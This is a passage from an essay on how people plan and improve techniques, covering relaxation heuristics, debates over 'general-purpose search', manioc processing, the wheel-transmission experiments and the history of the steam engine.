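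When moving between gems, people preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when a shorter path was available. This leaves more routes to choose from if the plan fails. The heuristic works on a grid the player has never seen, and it reduces the need to look ahead.

### Planning by leaving things out

Everyday problems rarely come with a fixed set of options. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) describes a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did a decent job of most such tasks despite facing each only once, so he can't have had a stored routine for each.

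Wentworth thinks people handle such tasks by working with constraints, and rarely by listing complete plans. His main example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper has a dozen stores around town to choose from, so location hardly matters at first, but her calendar is nearly full. She looks for a free slot and ignores everything else. Then she picks a store close to where she will be at that time. Finally she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, and moves the trip to the end of the day.

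Computer scientists call this relaxing the problem. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide when she brings the other constraints back. Suppose the shopper has 20 free slots, 12 stores and five routes. That makes 1,200 complete plans, but if she settles the slot, the store and the route in turn, she considers at most 37 options. The number stays this low only when the choices have little effect on one another. If every store near her is closed in the slot she picked, she has to go back and pick another slot.

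The same method solves the Tower of London example. If the player ignores green, she only has to swap red and blue, which takes four moves: blue to the right peg, red to the middle, then blue and red back to the left. When she considers green again, the only difficulty is that it occupies the right peg. So she repairs her plan by moving green to the middle first and returning it at the end, without considering any other plan.

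### A maze without walls

Relaxation can also produce a heuristic that nobody has learned from past cases. Suppose someone has a map of a maze and wants the shortest way out. If she ignores the walls, the shortest path from any point is a straight line to the exit. From a point 3 metres west and 4 metres south of the exit, the distance is

√(3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>) = 5 metres.

Putting the walls back can't shorten the journey, so the true distance is at least 5 metres. If it takes 6 metres to reach that point from the entrance, every route through it is at least 11 metres long. Once she has found a 10-metre route, she can stop exploring from that point. Dropping a branch this way never discards the best route, which sometimes happens when a branch is dropped at a large loss.

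She can get a better estimate by ignoring fewer constraints. If the passages run only north–south and east–west, she can keep that constraint and still ignore the walls. The remaining distance is then at least 3 + 4 = 7 metres, and any route through the point is at least 13 metres long. But more realistic versions of a problem usually take more work to solve, and if she keeps every constraint, she has to solve the whole maze.

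People can discover this rule without solving any mazes, because it follows from the description of the problem. That makes relaxation especially useful for unfamiliar problems, where heuristics learned from experience may not apply. Relaxation does require other knowledge, in this case some geometry. Following the rule can also lead someone the wrong way, for instance when the exit is just behind a long wall.

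Wentworth also argues that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person can start with her calendar whether she is planning a workout, a meeting or a holiday, while someone with plenty of time but no car might do better to start with location. If he is right, a fairly small set of heuristics can serve a wide range of goals.

### Search, or a way of making heuristics?

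The whole process counts as search in Wentworth's broad sense. In the comments on his post, Oliver Sourbut objected that this sense would include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which gives the best answer to countless problems without comparing alternatives. Sourbut would reserve the word for processes that evaluate proposals. He added that a skilled thinker may need only one proposal, if it comes to mind quickly and proves good enough when evaluated.

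Another commenter, Leon Lang, doubted that people can do without generating candidates. An app that shows which stores are open has to go through a list of stores to find them, even though it seems to go straight to the answer. Wentworth replied that trying candidates is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones. Lang also thought the instruction to "relax the problem" was less clear than it sounds, since the planner has to know which constraints she can safely ignore. In the Tower of London example, ignoring green helped a great deal, but the puzzle's rules contain no hint to do so.

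Lang's summary suggests classifying relaxation as a way to turn a problem into a heuristic, which in turn produces a solution or an easier problem. Relaxation doesn't itself compare alternatives, so it isn't search in the ordinary sense, although solving the relaxed problem and repairing the result usually takes some search. A person could learn it as a habit, such as always starting with the tightest constraint. So a mind made of heuristics could include relaxation, but it would still need to try things out when the first simplification failed. The child with the logic puzzles went back to trial and error at about that point.

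Wentworth's account of grocery planning comes from reflection rather than an experiment, and he thinks much of the process is subconscious. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) gives it some independent support. Ho and colleagues argue that people simplify their mental representation of a task, whereas earlier theories generally assumed that people represent the task completely and then use heuristics to plan within it.

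### How much search people need

A person's conscious search is too slow to be extensive. Moderately skilled chess players consider four moves a minute. At that rate, people could consider about 20 candidates in the five minutes or so they spend on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The brain may compare far more possibilities outside awareness, but none of these experiments shows that it does.

People also seem to keep their plans short. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reports evidence that they look only a limited distance ahead when they plan a route, and *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that they put less effort into planning when their surroundings are unpredictable. That is often sensible, because a detailed plan is less useful when conditions may change before they can carry it out.

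Thinking longer doesn't always help either. Huys and colleagues cite research in which people with depression spent longer on the harder problems in a version of the Tower of London but did not make better choices.

Heuristics can fail when people do no search at all. Going to the nearest gem fails on two-thirds of Eluchans's grids, and the Tower of London example can't be solved without moving green. People solve such problems by using heuristics to choose a few alternatives to consider. So for problems that one person can solve in minutes, human generality seems to need only a little well-guided search. The experiments can't show how far this extends, because participants were given the rules and the available moves, which people often don't know when they face real problems.

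## Techniques improved by tradition without understanding

Participants in planning experiments have to solve each problem themselves, but outside the laboratory people usually copy someone else's solution. A cook who follows her grandmother's recipe does no search, even if generations of cooks experimented to develop it. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) describes the general process as the gradual accumulation of innovations across individuals and generations. If much of human ability comes from this process, people may owe a lot of their competence to heuristics that no individual worked out.

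### Getting the cyanide out of manioc

The best-known example comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root, and its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when the root's cells break. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for about two days before baking them into bread. Grating releases the poison, and washing, waiting and heat remove it. The work takes about a quarter of the women's day.

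The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage until almost none remained. The benefit of the early steps is obvious, because without them manioc tastes bitter and quickly makes people sick. A shorter process ending with boiling would solve both problems but leave a little cyanide, which can cause goitre and nerve damage if eaten for years. Henrich points out that Tukanoans would rarely see such cases, because their technique works. Even if the cases were common, people would struggle to connect them with a food they had eaten all their lives.

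Suppose a woman decides that the purpose of all this work is to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that don't affect the taste, and nobody gets sick right away. The change is sensible given the evidence she has, but her family may get sick years later. Experiments would hardly help her, because keeping or dropping each of five steps gives 32 versions of the recipe, and testing each in turn for ten years would take 320 years. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted tradition over their own judgement.

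Dan Sperber's colleagues in Paris have long doubted that people copy so blindly, and two researchers found a simpler explanation for the waiting period.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin asked Dufour whether the last steps affect the flavour. She replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and that the last steps take time but little effort. A woman might therefore keep the waiting period because the bread tastes better to her.

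This weakens Henrich's case for blind faith, but not his point that the technique does more than its users know. Mercier and Morin also accept that Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it. They suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

### A wheel that got faster down the chain

The history of manioc can't be repeated, so Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi created a small tradition in a laboratory in Lille. In their 2019 experiment, students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 settings. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top and downhill weights outward gives the wheel a better start but makes it harder to spin, so the best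 setting is a compromise.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so after 25 attempts each, the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum.

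To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would finish first. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and five in where the wheel's centre of mass lay. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved even though the wheels had. But the margin of error allowed for an improvement of about one point over the whole chain, so the test could have missed some learning.

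In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better but the other worse, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

### Did the students really learn nothing?

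In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon led by François Osiurak suspected that the test was flawed because students could answer "no difference" for any pair, and that answer was always wrong. This option would lower scores in every generation, so it can't explain the flat trend by itself, but it could make an improvement harder to detect. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and found that understanding increased along with speed.

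In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the pairs test were related to neither theory quality nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them, which is a different skill.

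They also question how much the task can show about invention. Participants moved four sliders on a screen and never handled the wheel. Because participants couldn't add a part or change the design, they could only rule out poor settings. If the task allowed so little reasoning, progress without reasoning is less surprising. Derex's team had argued that the wheel's simplicity made their case stronger. Only two properties affect its speed, while a bow has many more that interact, so people who can't understand the wheel are unlikely to understand a bow.

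Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, argued that theories of technological progress neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, replied that they had claimed only that technology can improve without better understanding, not that reasoning plays no role. They added that learning everything on one's own would take too long. Even someone who could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin would also need warm clothes and harpoons, and wouldn't have time to invent them all.

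A later experiment addressed the dispute more directly by including a task in which reasoning was useless. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested 900 people in chains of five. One group adjusted a simulated wheel, and a second adjusted four unexplained sliders that followed the same physics. A third group had sliders whose 20,736 settings paid random amounts, up to 40 pence, so a good setting gave no clue about where to find a better one.

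Payoffs in the random chains still rose, by about one pence per generation in the second experiment. People whose sliders followed the physics earned almost four pence more throughout, so being able to reason about the pattern raised earnings about as much as four generations of copying and luck. Most of that advantage appeared in the first three generations. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no difference to earnings.

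These results support a modest version of Derex's claim. Copying can improve a technique that nobody understands, but people progress faster when there is a pattern to find. Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Researchers interviewed bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt in Tanzania, and found that they had a limited grasp of the trade-offs in bow design. *Cultural evolution* (2021) takes this as a sign that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

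### A search spread over many people

A population can search for better techniques without anyone planning to. People produce variations when they make mistakes, run out of an ingredient or try something new. The results show how well each variation works, and people select among them when they decide whom to copy. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, selective copying of successful solutions is enough for a technique to improve. Each person can follow a rule as simple as "do what the best cook does".

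That rule works only if success is visible. When the benefit is as hard to see as it is with manioc, selection has to work another way. For example, families that skip a step may have fewer healthy children to carry on their version. This is much slower, and a step could spread sooner if people happened to like how it made the food taste.

Numbers help a population find improvements. If each person has a chance *p* of stumbling on an improvement in a generation, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

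1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an improvement, the chance that at least one person finds it is 2% in a band of 20 and 63% in a population of 1,000. Once someone finds it, everyone else can copy it.

However, a group isn't necessarily better than an individual who makes the same number of attempts. On a task that involved combining innovations, people who worked alone over repeated sessions outperformed chains and groups with the same total time. The main advantages of a tradition are that it can make many attempts at once and continue after its members die.

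Planning is far faster than trial and error when it is possible. Suppose 100 households each try one change per generation of 25 years. In 1,000 years they will test 4,000 changes. A planner who considered four options a minute, like a moderately skilled chess player, would get through 4,000 in under 17 hours. But she has to predict how each option would turn out, and nobody in the Amazon could have predicted the effects of cyanide. The households find out by eating the food, although some of them will be poisoned.

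Inherited techniques also give people little help when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that adapting a technique to a new situation often requires knowing why it worked. A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay described a case from the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. After a bad harvest pushed up prices, farmers sold their processed cassava, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields. They might have been hungry enough to do it anyway, but they had little way of knowing how dangerous it was.

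### Could a tradition have built the steam engine?

The same question came up in the discussion of Vendrov's post on whether training produces search. Vendrov doubted that search sets humans apart from other species, and gave more credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge. A commenter agreed that culture matters but replied that heuristics alone could never produce a printing press or a steam engine, unless long evolutionary trial and error had first supplied those heuristics. The commenter thought it important that people could build steam engines without first breeding better engineers for generations.

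The steam engine was developed with plenty of trial and error. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first successful piston engine in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the steam so that it condensed and air pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen could draw on existing pumps and decades of experiments with air pressure. Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who later worked on such engines, reported that Newcomen spent ten years on the engine and discovered a crucial improvement by accident. Cold water leaked into the cylinder through a flaw in the metal, and the steam condensed so quickly that the piston broke part of the machine. After that, Newcomen sprayed water into the cylinder on purpose.

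Engineers built and adjusted Newcomen engines for the next 50 years, but the engines still wasted most of their heat. In the winter of 1763–64, James Watt was repairing a model of one in Glasgow and measured how much steam it used. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because the cold water chilled the metal and the next load of steam had to heat it again. The cylinder needed to be hot to save steam and cold to condense it. In 1765 he realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, which would let the cylinder stay hot.

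Watt's solution looks more like planning than tradition. He identified two conflicting requirements and changed the design to remove the conflict. This took him about two years, after half a century of practice had failed to do it. But he needed an existing engine to improve, and he didn't have a commercial version running until 1776. That version depended on accurately bored cylinders, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson could make because he had developed a better way to bore cannon.

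Later progress in Cornwall looked more like the wheel experiment. From 1811, a monthly report listed how much water the engines at various mines raised per bushel of coal, so engineers could see which designs worked best and copy them. By the early 1840s, the average engine on the list did about three times as much work per bushel. Physicists didn't have a sound theory of heat engines until around 1850. The Cornish engineers reasoned about their machines rather than copying blindly, but they made large improvements without knowing the underlying physics.

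The commenter was therefore right that people didn't need to breed better engineers, though Vendrov's alternative was never biological breeding. A tradition can spread a new design within a few years. The record also supports the claim that a bundle of heuristics takes long trial and error to develop. Watt's condenser is the best evidence that individual search can add something that trial and error is slow to find, but nobody knows how long the engine builders would have taken to find it without him.
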